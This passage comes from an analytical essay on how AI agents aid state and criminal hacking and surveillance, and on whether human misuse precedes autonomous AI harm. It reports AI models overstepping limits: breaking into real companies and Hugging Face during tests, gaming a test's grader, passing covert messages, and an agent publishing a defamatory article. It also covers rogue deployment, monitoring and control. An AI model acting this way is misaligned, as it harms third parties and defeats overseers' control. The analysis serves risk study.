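of the time. With *u* and *r* both at 20 days, that is half the time. If agents cut *r* to one day, it is 95%. Defenders could try to find each program sooner, but even if they cut *u* from 20 days to five, the attackers would still have a working tool 83% of the time.

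These figures are invented, and Anthropic also qualifies its claim, writing that attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory". Its argument concerns defences that recognise a program by its appearance. A rebuilt program still has to do something conspicuous, such as copying a whole mailbox, which software can look for without a signature. Agents also can't test a tool against an analyst who asks why an ambassador's account has a new device. But watching behaviour takes more staff and produces more false alarms than matching signatures, so defenders spend more whichever method they use.

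Banning the group from Claude removes only one of its possible suppliers. Feike Hacquebord, a researcher at the security company TrendAI, points out in LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* that state-backed attackers need access to powerful models but do not have to own them. ITPro reports that Russian hackers have also been adapting and retraining open models for their own intelligence needs.

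### Watching more people with fewer officials

Some states are hostile mainly to their own citizens and to those who have fled abroad. To surveil them, these states used to need enough engineers to build the systems and enough analysts to read what those systems collected.

In Mali, a single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, used the model in place of engineers to design a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. Anthropic reports that the platform covers all three of the country's mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards. It collects call records, texts and phone conversations, identifies a speaker who switches SIM cards, flags people who use encryption and matches individuals against the national biometric register. It also writes a dossier on any phone number that an official enters. Malian law requires a court order for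 some of these records, but the consultant had the warrant check removed from the dossier feature.

Another model, running on the intelligence service's own computers, produces the dossiers, and Claude never read any of the intercepted calls. When Anthropic banned the consultant, it stopped further design work but had no control over the finished platform, which kept running. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, which gives some idea of what a dossier can lead to.

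In China, AI reduced the need for analysts. According to Anthropic, a unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups once had many teams and is now a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The case study behind this describes one operator with four lines of work. The operator used Claude to turn sources in several languages into Chinese dossiers on Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The templates had fields for each person's scandals and activities related to China, and for a "handle", the officials' word for something to use as leverage.

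The monthly figure needs care because it appears only in Anthropic's overview, and the case study gives no count. The company also does not explain how it knows the unit's former size. "Thousands" must mean at least 2,000 a month, or about 90 per working day. One person reading them all in an eight-hour day would have about five minutes for each. Even if the office has several people, many of these investigations are probably completed templates that nobody has examined closely. An Iranian organisation with seven departments and offices across the provinces claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year, or about 530 a month. Its profiles may have been more thorough, but the comparison suggests the volume an office can now produce without a large staff.

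Mistakes also have different consequences here. If a model invents a password, the spy finds out as soon as he tries it. If it wrongly identifies a teacher in Hong Kong as a protest organiser, the claim may stay in a file for years, and the teacher suffers for it while the security service loses very little. A service that mainly wants people to feel watched may tolerate many such errors.

### Students and other outsiders

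Governments used outsiders like the Malian consultant for such work long before they had language models. In *CYBERUK 2024*, Keast-Butler (2024), the director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, described a growing market of "hacking outfits and data brokers" at China's disposal. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries accused three Chinese technology companies of attacking critical networks around the world on the state's behalf, according to The Independent's *China and Russia posing ‘significant threat’ to UK in cyberspace, NCSC warns* (2025). Foreign governments could publicly name those companies, but agents let much smaller outfits take on similar work.

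One example is a group that Anthropic traced to Changsha, in China's Hunan province. Two of its members were undergraduates studying computing and communications. One of them had interned at a Chinese security company and was being considered for an offensive hacking job at another. The group targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several regions. It took students' personal data from an education company and names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

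While the group's members were away, agents kept searching security products and network equipment for unknown flaws. One of these searches found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Thirteen other agents ran on a timer and collected public material from American military and government websites, which another program summarised in the style of an intelligence report.

Anthropic calls this espionage and notes that the material matched state intelligence priorities, but it doesn't name a sponsor. Some of the evidence is hard to reconcile with a simple state operation. The agents scanned organisations worldwide, yet Anthropic reports that the members concentrated their own hands-on break-ins on victims inside China. They may have been contractors, students building a portfolio for job interviews, or freelancers who hoped to sell what they found. A few years ago, the amount of work alone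 would have pointed to a well-funded organisation, but now two or three capable people could have done it.

Language was once an obstacle too. An operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria who could report on armed Uyghur units. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, in western China, and the Chinese government considers those units terrorists. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect, translated replies as they came in and, in the role of an expert, checked whether the approach was convincing. It declined some other requests, including one for covert interrogation. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

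That uncertainty is useful to a hostile government. Investigators used to recognise state hackers partly by the quality of their custom-made tools, but Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable guide to who is behind an operation. State-linked groups and extortion gangs have both used ARTEX, and iTnews reports that CrowdStrike attributed the attacks on South Korean financial institutions to an individual in China rather than to a confirmed state group. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to punish as well as detect. Another government can hardly impose sanctions on Beijing over the work of two undergraduates unless it can show that Beijing asked for it.

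Using commercial models has also exposed some contractors. Anthropic learned about the job interview and the courses because the students did their work on its servers, where it could see far more than a victim would. A careful government would have its contractors use open-weight models on their own machines. Nobody has yet shown that a government chose an outsider because AI had made it possible. The evidence for this gain is therefore weaker than for the other two. It shows that outsiders can do more, and it is reasonable to expect governments to take advantage of that.

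### Has the gap closed?

Anthropic concludes from its cases that AI has "leveled the playing field" between states and everyone else, and that intent now distinguishes them more than sophistication does. Otto (2026) described this in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* as the end of state hackers' advantage in skill. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, had covered a similar warning from Google the day before.

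The numbers of targets give the claim some support.

| Operation | Apparent operator | Organisations targeted | Known break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| European political parties, 2026 | One activist | 42 | At least 14 |
| Claude Code campaign, 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 | A handful |
| Drone and diplomatic espionage, 2026 | Russian-linked group | More than 20 | At least 8 |
| Hunan group, 2026 | Unclear; includes two students | About 50 | At least 3 |
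| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | Chinese-linked group | More than 200 | 9 confirmed, perhaps 140 |

The French-speaking activist went after more organisations than the Russian-linked group and used similar methods, including sub-agents, custom tools and automated sorting of stolen data. But a political party's website is usually much easier to break into than a defence ministry, so counting each as one target overstates the activist's capability relative to the group's.

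Vapor Panda's campaign also shows that states can use the same programs to pull further ahead. Meyers told Korean reporters that the group was already sophisticated before it used AI to go after hundreds of organisations at once, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. If agents multiply everyone's output by ten, a lone hacker who could attack four organisations can attack forty, and a state service can go from four hundred to four thousand. The ratio between them stays the same, but the difference grows tenfold. The gap narrows only if agents help weak attackers more than strong ones. They probably do when the weak attacker lacks technical knowledge, since an expert gains less from being told what he already knows. They help much less when the weak attacker lacks something a model can't supply.

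A model can't supply years of accumulated intelligence. To break into a Greek government body, Vapor Panda's operator gave the agents a copy of its mail directory from 2022, with security keys that apparently still worked, and then a network key that he said came from an email leak in May 2024. The agents carried out the rest of the break-in, but without the old files they would have had to find another way in. Criminals can buy old data too, and the activist loaded his search engine with data from other people's breaches. But they are less likely than a state to have a four-year-old file on the right ministry, because few of them had a reason to keep it.

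States can also reach people and equipment in person. SiliconANGLE describes Chinese-linked operators installing spying software on travellers' unattended laptops inside China. In May 2026 a British court convicted a border officer and a former Hong Kong trade official of spying on dissidents for China, according to Fortune (2026). The convictions show that a state can't always protect its agents abroad. They can go to prison, as can a gang like the seven suspects in South Korea, whereas a hacker who works from his own country with its government's approval has little to fear from foreign police.

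States can also be more patient than criminals. A criminal who breaks into a power company wants to be paid before somebody notices, while a state may only want to keep its access in case it needs to cut the power during a war. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* (2026) reports that many experts think China is preparing to do this. In the 2025 campaign, the intruders seem to have passed their access on to other teams for longer-term use. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and the organisations around it in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% were linked to states. The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that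 Richard Horne, the centre's chief executive, described such activity as the opening exchanges of future conflicts. Even if AI had made intent matter more than skill, states would probably still dominate here, since few others have a reason to break in and wait. The 75% figure is therefore weak evidence about skill, though it does indicate who is behind most of these incidents.

The greatest difference is in how the information can be used. The activist could publish people's names and expose them to harassment, but a government also has its own broadcasters and police. The operator recruiting in Syria looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, which gives leverage only to someone who can have those relatives detained. In another Chinese case, a police academy student got Claude, after an initial refusal, to name ten private citizens for measures such as coercive questioning and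 close monitoring. A lone operator could produce the same list but would have nobody to carry out the measures.

So the gap has narrowed for one part of the job: breaking into organisations with ordinary defences by familiar methods and sorting the stolen data. Anthropic goes too far in treating that part as the whole job. The change is still bad news for these organisations, because they can no longer assume that attacks of this size come only from states, which have no interest in them.

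### What the forecasts add

In its annual report of 3 November 2026, the NCSC judged that states are highly likely to remain the greatest threat. Horne said that China "highly likely has the intent and is best positioned" to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure, in a speech quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" normally means a probability of about 80 to 90%. The centre's most specific forecast, however, is about financially motivated criminals, whom it expects to use AI-powered malware against infrastructure such as power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. It forecasts that states will routinely use AI to pursue their political aims,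 and the October campaigns suggest that this is already largely true.

An earlier forecast, made by the NCSC in 2025, has held up less well. The agency expected that in the near term only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations, while most other groups would adapt models that were already available. Most other groups did adapt available models, but doing so has taken individuals and gangs further than the forecast seemed to allow. States such as China have largely relied on adapting available models too.

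The British incident figures don't show how much state activity has grown. In April 2026 Horne said there were four nationally significant incidents a week, most of them now traceable to foreign governments, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). That rate would give about 200 a year, but ITPro reports only 80 for the year to August 2026, down from 204 the year before. The centre may have changed what it counts, and both figures predate the autumn.

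Agents that could run a whole campaign against a well-defended network for weeks or months without supervision are still a forecast. The length of the tasks that AI can complete has recently doubled about every seven or eight months, and if that trend continues, such agents would become feasible around 2028 to 2030. This estimate also assumes that success on test problems carries over to real networks, where defenders respond. Governments would have strong reasons to build these agents early, and the money and computing power to run many at once. As costs fell, a mid-level criminal gang might acquire skills in breaking into networks that only the largest intelligence agencies used to have, though it would still lack a state's police and broadcasters.

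## Whether human misuse is likelier to come before autonomous AI harm

In the attacks described so far, people chose the victims or at least set out to harm someone. Agents that can run a long campaign without supervision could also do damage that nobody ordered. Governments and AI companies have limited money and staff for safety, so it matters which danger is likely to become serious first. Many people expect misuse to come first.

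### The argument for misuse first

In 2023 Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked experts how AI would have changed life by 2040. *Experts Imagine the Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040* (Rainie and Anderson, 2024) collects more than 150 of their replies. In one, Devin Fidler, a foresight strategist and the founder of Rethinkery.com, suggested that whatever a rogue AI might do, a "rogue person somewhere" would probably try first. He thought the debate had become fixated on AI spiralling out of control, which he compared to worrying about an asteroid when a wildfire is heading for your house.

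Fidler doesn't spell out his reasons, but his claim seems to need four steps:

1. People who want to do harm already exist.
2. A person can supply whatever the model lacks.
3. So any given harm becomes possible through misuse before an AI system could cause it alone.
4. Once the harm is possible, somebody tries it fairly soon.

In invoice fraud, a model that writes a convincing fake invoice can't collect the money without a bank account. A fraudster who already has an account can use the model today, without waiting for an AI system that can open its own.

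Some simple algebra shows how long the wait might be. Suppose a harm requires a level of ability *K*, the model has *M*, and a person adds *h*. Misuse becomes possible when *M* + *h* reaches *K*, while the model can do it alone only when *M* reaches *K*. If *M* rises by *g* a year, misuse becomes possible

*h*/*g*

years earlier. With *h* at 20 points and *g* at 10 points a year, that is two years. If models improve by 40 points a year, it is six months. Human help therefore gives misuse a head start, but the head start gets shorter as models improve faster, and it disappears if the person has nothing to add.

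Many of the experts shared Fidler's priorities. The Imagining the Digital Future Center reports that a large share of them worried less about AI going rogue than about people doing worse versions of what they already did with digital tools. But being more worried about misuse doesn't mean they predicted it would come first, and they were writing in 2023, before agents could do much.

### Testing the steps

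The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned belonged to malicious people, but agents can also cause harm without a malicious user, and far more people use them for honest work than for crime. As an invented example, if 10,000 criminals each used agents for 100 attacks a year, they would make a million attempts. If honest users gave agents ten billion tasks a year and one in ten thousand went badly wrong, there would also be a million accidents. Most of the accidents would be minor, because nobody would be aiming them at anything valuable, but a low failure rate can still produce a lot of harm when the number of tasks is large enough.

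An incident with Anthropic's Mythos 5 model shows how this can happen. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) describes an exercise in which testers asked the model to attack a fictional company's network and find a piece of secret data. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. To reach the fictional company, the model published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems. The model had correctly concluded that it was on the open internet, but then reasoned its way back to believing that it was in a simulation.

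The claim that people can supply what a model lacks is more convincing. An AI system might be able to act in thousands of places at once, and its copies might be hard to switch off. A criminal can gain both advantages by running thousands of agents on rented machines in several countries. In principle, he can get an AI to do anything it could do alone by telling it to and not interfering, but he needs access to a model that will obey him.

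Access is a serious problem for the argument, because AI companies have the most capable models before any outsider can use them. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 and didn't make them generally available until June. Until then, only selected partners could use them, for defensive work. An ordinary criminal would have had to steal access or wait four months, while a model with a dangerous flaw would already have been inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise argues that certain kinds of misaligned behaviour are more likely to lead to catastrophe through Anthropic's own use of its models than through customers' use. If models improve quickly, a delay of several months could remove most of the head start that misuse gets from human help.

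It is less clear what a flawed model could do from inside an AI company. METR, a research group that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI, studied this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It focused on rogue deployments, which are roughly agents that run without the company's knowledge or permission. According to URIBurner's summary of the study, *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), the main finding was that agents at the time could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it robust. If that is right, these models were not yet hard to switch off.

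Developers may also be better at blocking malicious users than at noticing a flawed model. Someone who wants help with a crime usually has to ask for it, and a filter can catch the request, but a hidden flaw in a model involves no such request. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, acknowledge that the company's safety policy had until then come into force mainly to address high-stakes misuse by humans. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that when a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught it to pass such tests.

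Developers' filters against misuse have also had gaps. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic ran these chats from May 2025 to April 2026 without the filters meant to stop a model from helping to build biological weapons. Amodei says the company has seen and blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for such weapons. Both human misuse and autonomous AI harm can therefore get past a developer, though the developer at least knows what a dangerous request looks like.

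The argument is weakest for the worst harms. Some of them might require planning, speed or coordination beyond any human's ability, so a person could add little and *h* would be close to zero. Few people want such harms, either. Thieves want money and governments usually want to survive, so fewer people would try to destroy an economy or permanently take power away from everybody than would try invoice fraud. Such harms could therefore remain possible for years without anyone attempting them.

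Biological weapons are an exception. In the Elon collection, the sociologist Howard Rheingold feared that antisocial individuals would gain weapons of mass destruction that only states had been able to make. A person can supply the laboratory and physical labor that a model lacks, so misuse would probably come long before autonomous harm. Most of Fidler's own examples are milder, such as con artists, sales bots and social media manipulators. His argument works well for these because many people want to cheat others and the work still needs some human help.

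### How severity changes the answer

If the argument is strong for common harms and weak for some of the worst, there is no single answer to which comes first. One has to choose a level of severity and compare the rates at that level. Suppose that harms at least that severe happen through misuse at an average rate of *m* a year and through autonomous AI at a rate of *a*. If the rates stay constant and the two kinds of event are independent, the chance that misuse comes first is

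*m*/(*m* + *a*)

In any short stretch of time, the odds that an event is misuse rather than autonomous harm are *m* to *a*. These odds stay the same over time, so they also apply to the first event, whenever it comes.

The following rates are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose that for a harm on the scale of a large data theft, the rate of misuse, *m*, is 0.3 and the rate of autonomous AI harm, *a*, is 0.1. Misuse then comes first with probability 0.3/0.4, or 75%. If *m* is 0.01 and *a* is 0.02 for a catastrophe, the probability drops to 0.01/0.03, or about 33%. Somebody who accepted both sets of rates could consistently expect misuse to cause the first large data theft and autonomous AI to cause the first catastrophe. Some of the disagreement about which will come first may come from people having different harms in mind.

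The 33% is also easy to misread because the formula assumes that one of the two events eventually happens. At these rates, the average wait until the first catastrophe of either kind is 33 years. Over the next ten years, the chances are about 74% that neither happens, 17% that an autonomous catastrophe comes first, and 9% that misuse comes first.

Constant rates are a bad assumption for a technology that changes every few months. If both rates grow by the same proportion, the formula still works because the odds between them don't change. If one grows faster, today's odds can be very misleading. Suppose the misuse rate stays at 0.01 while the autonomous rate starts at 0.001 and doubles every year. Today's rates give a 91% chance that misuse comes first. With the growth included, the chance is only about 8%, because the autonomous rate overtakes the misuse rate in the fourth year, probably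 before either kind of harm has occurred.

The same growth matters much less for a more common harm, because a misuse event will often happen before the autonomous rate catches up. If the misuse rate is 0.3 and the autonomous rate starts at 0.03, doubling the autonomous rate every year lowers the chance that misuse comes first from 91% to 66%. Current rates are therefore a weaker guide to which will come first when the harm is rarer.

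The assumption of independence may also fail. A company might release a powerful model with a flaw that makes it both easy to misuse and prone to act without instructions. Both rates would then jump together, and the two kinds of harm might occur within weeks of each other, in which case their order would hardly matter. A single event can also involve both kinds. If a criminal uses agents to attack a bank and they spread to twenty hospitals he did not mean to target, the attack on the bank is misuse and the damage to the hospitals is autonomous harm. The formula does not account for such a case, and it also assumes that investigators can tell afterwards which kind of harm occurred.

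### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The case of MJ Rathbun, an AI agent that published a defamatory article about the Matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh, shows how hard that can be. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents that had come out only weeks earlier. In February 2026 it offered Matplotlib a change that would make some code run faster. Shambaugh rejected the change because the project requires a human to be involved in new code. The volunteers had also set the task aside for beginners. In his second post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh writes that he had spent longer describing the task than doing it would have taken, so that a newcomer could learn from it.

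The agent replied with a link to an article on its own blog. As the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted, the agent accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping and told him that his prejudice was hurting the project. Shambaugh thought the agent was trying to bully its way into widely used software by damaging his reputation. About a quarter of the online comments he read took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to its article without seeing his account or the original discussion. The technology site Ars Technica then attributed quotations to Shambaugh in its coverage of the story, but withdrew the article and admitted that an AI had made them up. A second AI system had therefore misrepresented him within days, presumably again without anyone intending it.

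At that point nobody knew who ran the agent, and Shambaugh considered two explanations. A person might have told it to write the article, or told it in advance to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Or the behaviour might have developed from the agent's "soul" document, a text file that describes its personality. Both an OpenClaw agent and the person who sets it up can edit this file. The default version tells the agent to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking for help. Shambaugh thought an agent with these instructions might have treated the rejection as an attack on its purpose, and that writing an indignant article was consistent with being resourceful and opinionated.

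Some people doubted that the agent had acted alone. After Schneier (2026) relayed the story in *Malicious AI*, a reader named Daniel Feenberg replied that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. A commenter on Shambaugh's post thought the operator had very probably wanted to punish Shambaugh. The commenter added that the operator need not have asked for a hit piece, because asking for an emotional reply arguing against discrimination would have been enough.

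The operator, who came forward in mid-February, called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated machine and had switched between models from several companies, which would have made it harder for any one company to see what the agent was doing. Scheduled jobs kept the agent running with very little supervision, according to a summary of the later post on The Shamblog. By then the soul document contained the line "Don't stand down", and the operator said he did not know which model had added or changed some of its lines. He also apologised to Shambaugh, The Decoder reports.

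The case counts as autonomous harm if, as the operator says, he never asked for the article. If he wrote "Don't stand down" himself and hoped for a fight, it is closer to misuse. His account is plausible because an agent that can rewrite its own instructions can end up with instructions nobody chose. His embarrassing admission that he barely watched the agent also lends his account some credibility, but admitting neglect is much less damaging than admitting harassment, and he remained anonymous. Autonomous harm through neglect seems somewhat more likely than misuse. His messages to the agent and a dated history of the soul document would help settle the question.

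Shambaugh sees "a distinction with little difference" between a few malicious people with many agents and badly supervised agents rewriting their own goals. He is right as far as the person named in the article is concerned. The distinction matters somewhat for preventing another such article, because the threat of a lawsuit might stop a person who enjoys harassing strangers but would do nothing about an agent whose owner isn't paying attention.

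### Should the distinction go?

Richard Ngo had made a more general case against the distinction over a year earlier. *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024), a talk based on research he had done at OpenAI, proposes that people who work on AI risk stop dividing it into misuse and misalignment. When AI is only a tool, it is easy to separate what the user does from what the tool does. But as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something by itself. An agent with a bad order and an agent with a bad goal of its own may then behave in exactly the same way, differing only in where their goals came from.

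Ngo thinks the defences overlap as well. Monitoring users' requests for misuse takes much of the same equipment as monitoring a model's behaviour for misalignment. Someone might secretly train a model to turn harmful when it encounters a particular phrase, or a model might acquire a hidden aim that it pursues only in certain circumstances, and either way researchers have to find the inputs that suddenly change its behaviour. Ngo also compares hidden messages between AI systems to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Both are inputs that lead a model to do something bad, and it matters little whether a person or another model sends them.

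He argues that the more important question for governments is who is involved and how powerful they are. Military programmes have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, though people usually treat these weapons as a misuse problem in which terrorists get hold of an openly published model. A state will have capable models whether or not anyone publishes them. Restricting open models looks sensible if terrorists are the main worry, but open models might help defenders if the main worry is states. Likewise, a misaligned model on a single server in the Bahamas poses a different problem from one deployed throughout a major army.

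Ngo would replace both categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems trying to take power illegitimately. It could be a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation, and outsiders usually don't need to know whether its people or its AIs are in charge. The idea partly fits cases like MJ Rathbun's, since website owners and victims can act before anyone has established what the operator wanted. But neither the agent nor its operator was obviously trying to take power, and the definition would also exclude much accidental harm.

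The best reply to Ngo is that whether the developer can trust the model depends on how the harm starts. A well-trained model can help defend against a malicious user by refusing the request, and another copy of it can check conversations for signs of crime. But if the model itself is the danger, its refusals don't protect against aims it already has, and a second copy may share the flaw it is supposed to detect. The remedies also differ in scale. Banning a malicious customer stops only that customer, who may open another account, while a flaw in a model is present in every copy, so the developer may have to withdraw or retrain it for millions of people.

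Courts also need the distinction. They can punish a person for ordering an attack, which may deter others. If nobody ordered it, they have to decide instead whether the operator or the developer was careless. Ngo observes that the right response depends on who is involved, but that is, if anything, a reason to add categories rather than remove one. His proposal works better for engineers who build shared monitoring tools than for people who investigate incidents afterwards or set priorities.

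### The record to December 2026

So far, human misuse has done far more damage than AI acting on its own. The activist, the extortion gangs and the state groups together deliberately took records on millions of people. The cases of AI acting on its own that researchers know best did much less harm, and happened in 2026 while AI companies were testing their own models.

OpenAI disclosed the best-known of these on 21 July. According to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, to find out how a test was grading them. Details later emerged of other cases, in which some agents had used an old wiki to pass messages to one another against the rules, and others had attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious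 code.

Anthropic then checked its own tests and announced three incidents, one of which involved Mythos 5. In another, the model Opus 4.7 could not get into its simulated target, so it found a real company with the same name online and broke into that instead. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Help Net Security quotes Anthropic as saying this was "the only case" in which a model kept attacking after concluding that the target was probably real. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 systems and got into one company's application, but stopped after working out that the company was not part of the exercise.

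Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, which the company did not find until August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. This is some evidence that such incidents are rare, although in most of those transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to attack anyone. The first search covered roughly 141,000 test runs in which the model might have had internet access, and it found three incidents, or about one per 47,000 runs. Neither figure is much evidence about ordinary use, because the models in the tests were asked to hack and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products.

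People disagree about whether these cases count as autonomous harm. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that they were best understood as the result of the configuration mistake, not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to a list of criticisms of the company that Zvi discusses. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence in the Hugging Face case that agents act of their own volition, and points out that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Kapoor and Narayanan also see mainly a security failure, and say known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

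The configuration mistake explains how the models reached the internet, but not everything they did there. Opus 4.7 and the research model had the same kind of opportunity, and both concluded that their target was probably real, but only Opus 4.7 continued. Something about the models or their reasoning must also have mattered. We can classify these cases without settling whether software can have volition. Nobody intended to harm the real companies, so this was not misuse of the models. Where a model wrongly believed that a company was part of the test, "mistake" is a better word than "misalignment", but the Opus 4.7 run that continued despite concluding its target was probably real is hard to excuse as a mistake.

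The dates also offer a rough test of Fidler's claim. The Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to break into real organisations in mid-September 2025. Anthropic found four break-ins that nobody had asked an agent to carry out, the earliest in January 2026. Misuse came first, as Fidler's argument predicts, but only by about four months. Kapoor and Narayanan think computer attacks are unusually well suited to agents working alone. If so, human help adds relatively little to such attacks, and a short gap is to be expected. The gap may differ for other harms, and two dates are weak evidence because earlier incidents may have gone unnoticed.

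Counts of known cases also miss incidents of both kinds. A company usually learns that a gang has stolen its data when the gang demands payment, but no such demand alerts it when an agent enters the wrong system. AI companies have recently searched their own tests very thoroughly, whereas most criminals don't keep transcripts that anyone could search. Kapoor and Narayanan take some comfort that the behaviour became public while agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. They also admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

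Whether harm from autonomous AI stays small depends on why it has been small so far. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples in the report's unpublished version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

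The review was fairly lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers' reasoning matters more than their verdict. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much, a more capable successor may not be safe, and the value of *a* in the formula would rise with each generation. Anthropic's own rating has risen from "very low" in February to "low" in August, The Next Web reports.

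A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), looked at the risk from AI systems that automate AI research, which could speed up progress. It agrees that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Neither review gives a probability to put into the formula, and "low" might mean one in a hundred to one person and one in ten thousand to another. Together, the reviews suggest that past incidents are a poor guide to which of the rarest and worst harms will come first.

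### Priorities if misuse does come first

Even if misuse causes the first serious harm, governments should not necessarily deal with it first and leave autonomous AI for later, because the earlier harm may not be the larger one. Suppose a misuse event happens on average 0.3 times a year and costs $1 billion, while an autonomous AI event happens 0.02 times a year and costs $100 billion. Misuse would come first with a probability of about 94%, but the expected annual loss would be $300 million from misuse and $2 billion from autonomous AI. These numbers are invented, and with different ones misuse could cause the larger expected loss.

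Good defences can reverse which harm is likelier to come first. If filters and arrests cut the misuse rate for the large data theft from 0.3 to 0.05 a year while the autonomous rate stays at 0.1, the chance that misuse comes first falls from 75% to 33%. The total rate also falls, from 0.4 to 0.15 a year, but someone who looked only at which harm came first might think the situation had got worse.

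The order does affect the timetable. Many defences against misuse already exist and could be in place within months, and people are being robbed and spied on now, so there is a good case for spending heavily on those defences at once. Much of the work on autonomous harm is still research. Cotra calls the science of losing control of AI nascent, at best, with no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control. Research that takes years has to begin years before anyone needs the results, even if the harm it addresses comes second. She reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some of their training to improve safety, which allows a little more time for this work.

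Researchers disagree about what to do with that time. Kapoor and Narayanan would put additional money into control, meaning limits on what agents can do even if they misbehave, because they think it would achieve more than additional work on alignment. They also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. Control also works against some misuse, since an agent that can't reach the internet can't attack anyone on a criminal's behalf.

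Some of the best defenses are worth investing in whether human misuse or autonomous AI harm comes first. Opus 4.7 got into the real company partly through weak passwords, which is also how many of the criminals in the autumn of 2026 got in. Stronger passwords would have stopped both. Similarly, an office that receives ten thousand unexpected letters has to deal with them whether a lobbyist ordered them or a careless resident left an agent running over the weekend.

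## Invented public opinion and pressure on decision-makers

When an office receives ten thousand unexpected letters, staff notice the number before they have read them all. Officials often take that number as a sign of what the public wants, which makes it worth faking. An influence operation is a deceptive effort to shape opinion or decisions while hiding who is behind it. One way to run such an operation against an office that counts its letters is to invent the people who write them.

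### What a pile of letters tells an official

The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, says that elected officials, from county commissioners to presidents, have long used their mail to judge what voters care about. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner explain that many still do, despite constant polling, because writing a letter takes effort. Letters are a stronger signal when several constituents make the same point.

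Several letters making the same point are stronger evidence of public opinion than one only if the senders wrote independently. Suppose a letter against a proposed rule is twice as likely to arrive when most residents oppose the rule as when most support it. One letter then doubles the odds that most residents are opposed. Ten letters from people who have never spoken to each other multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But if one consultant sent all ten, and would have sent them whatever residents thought, the letters don't change the odds. Few officials do this calculation, but anyone who finds ten separate letters more convincing than one is reasoning in a similar way.

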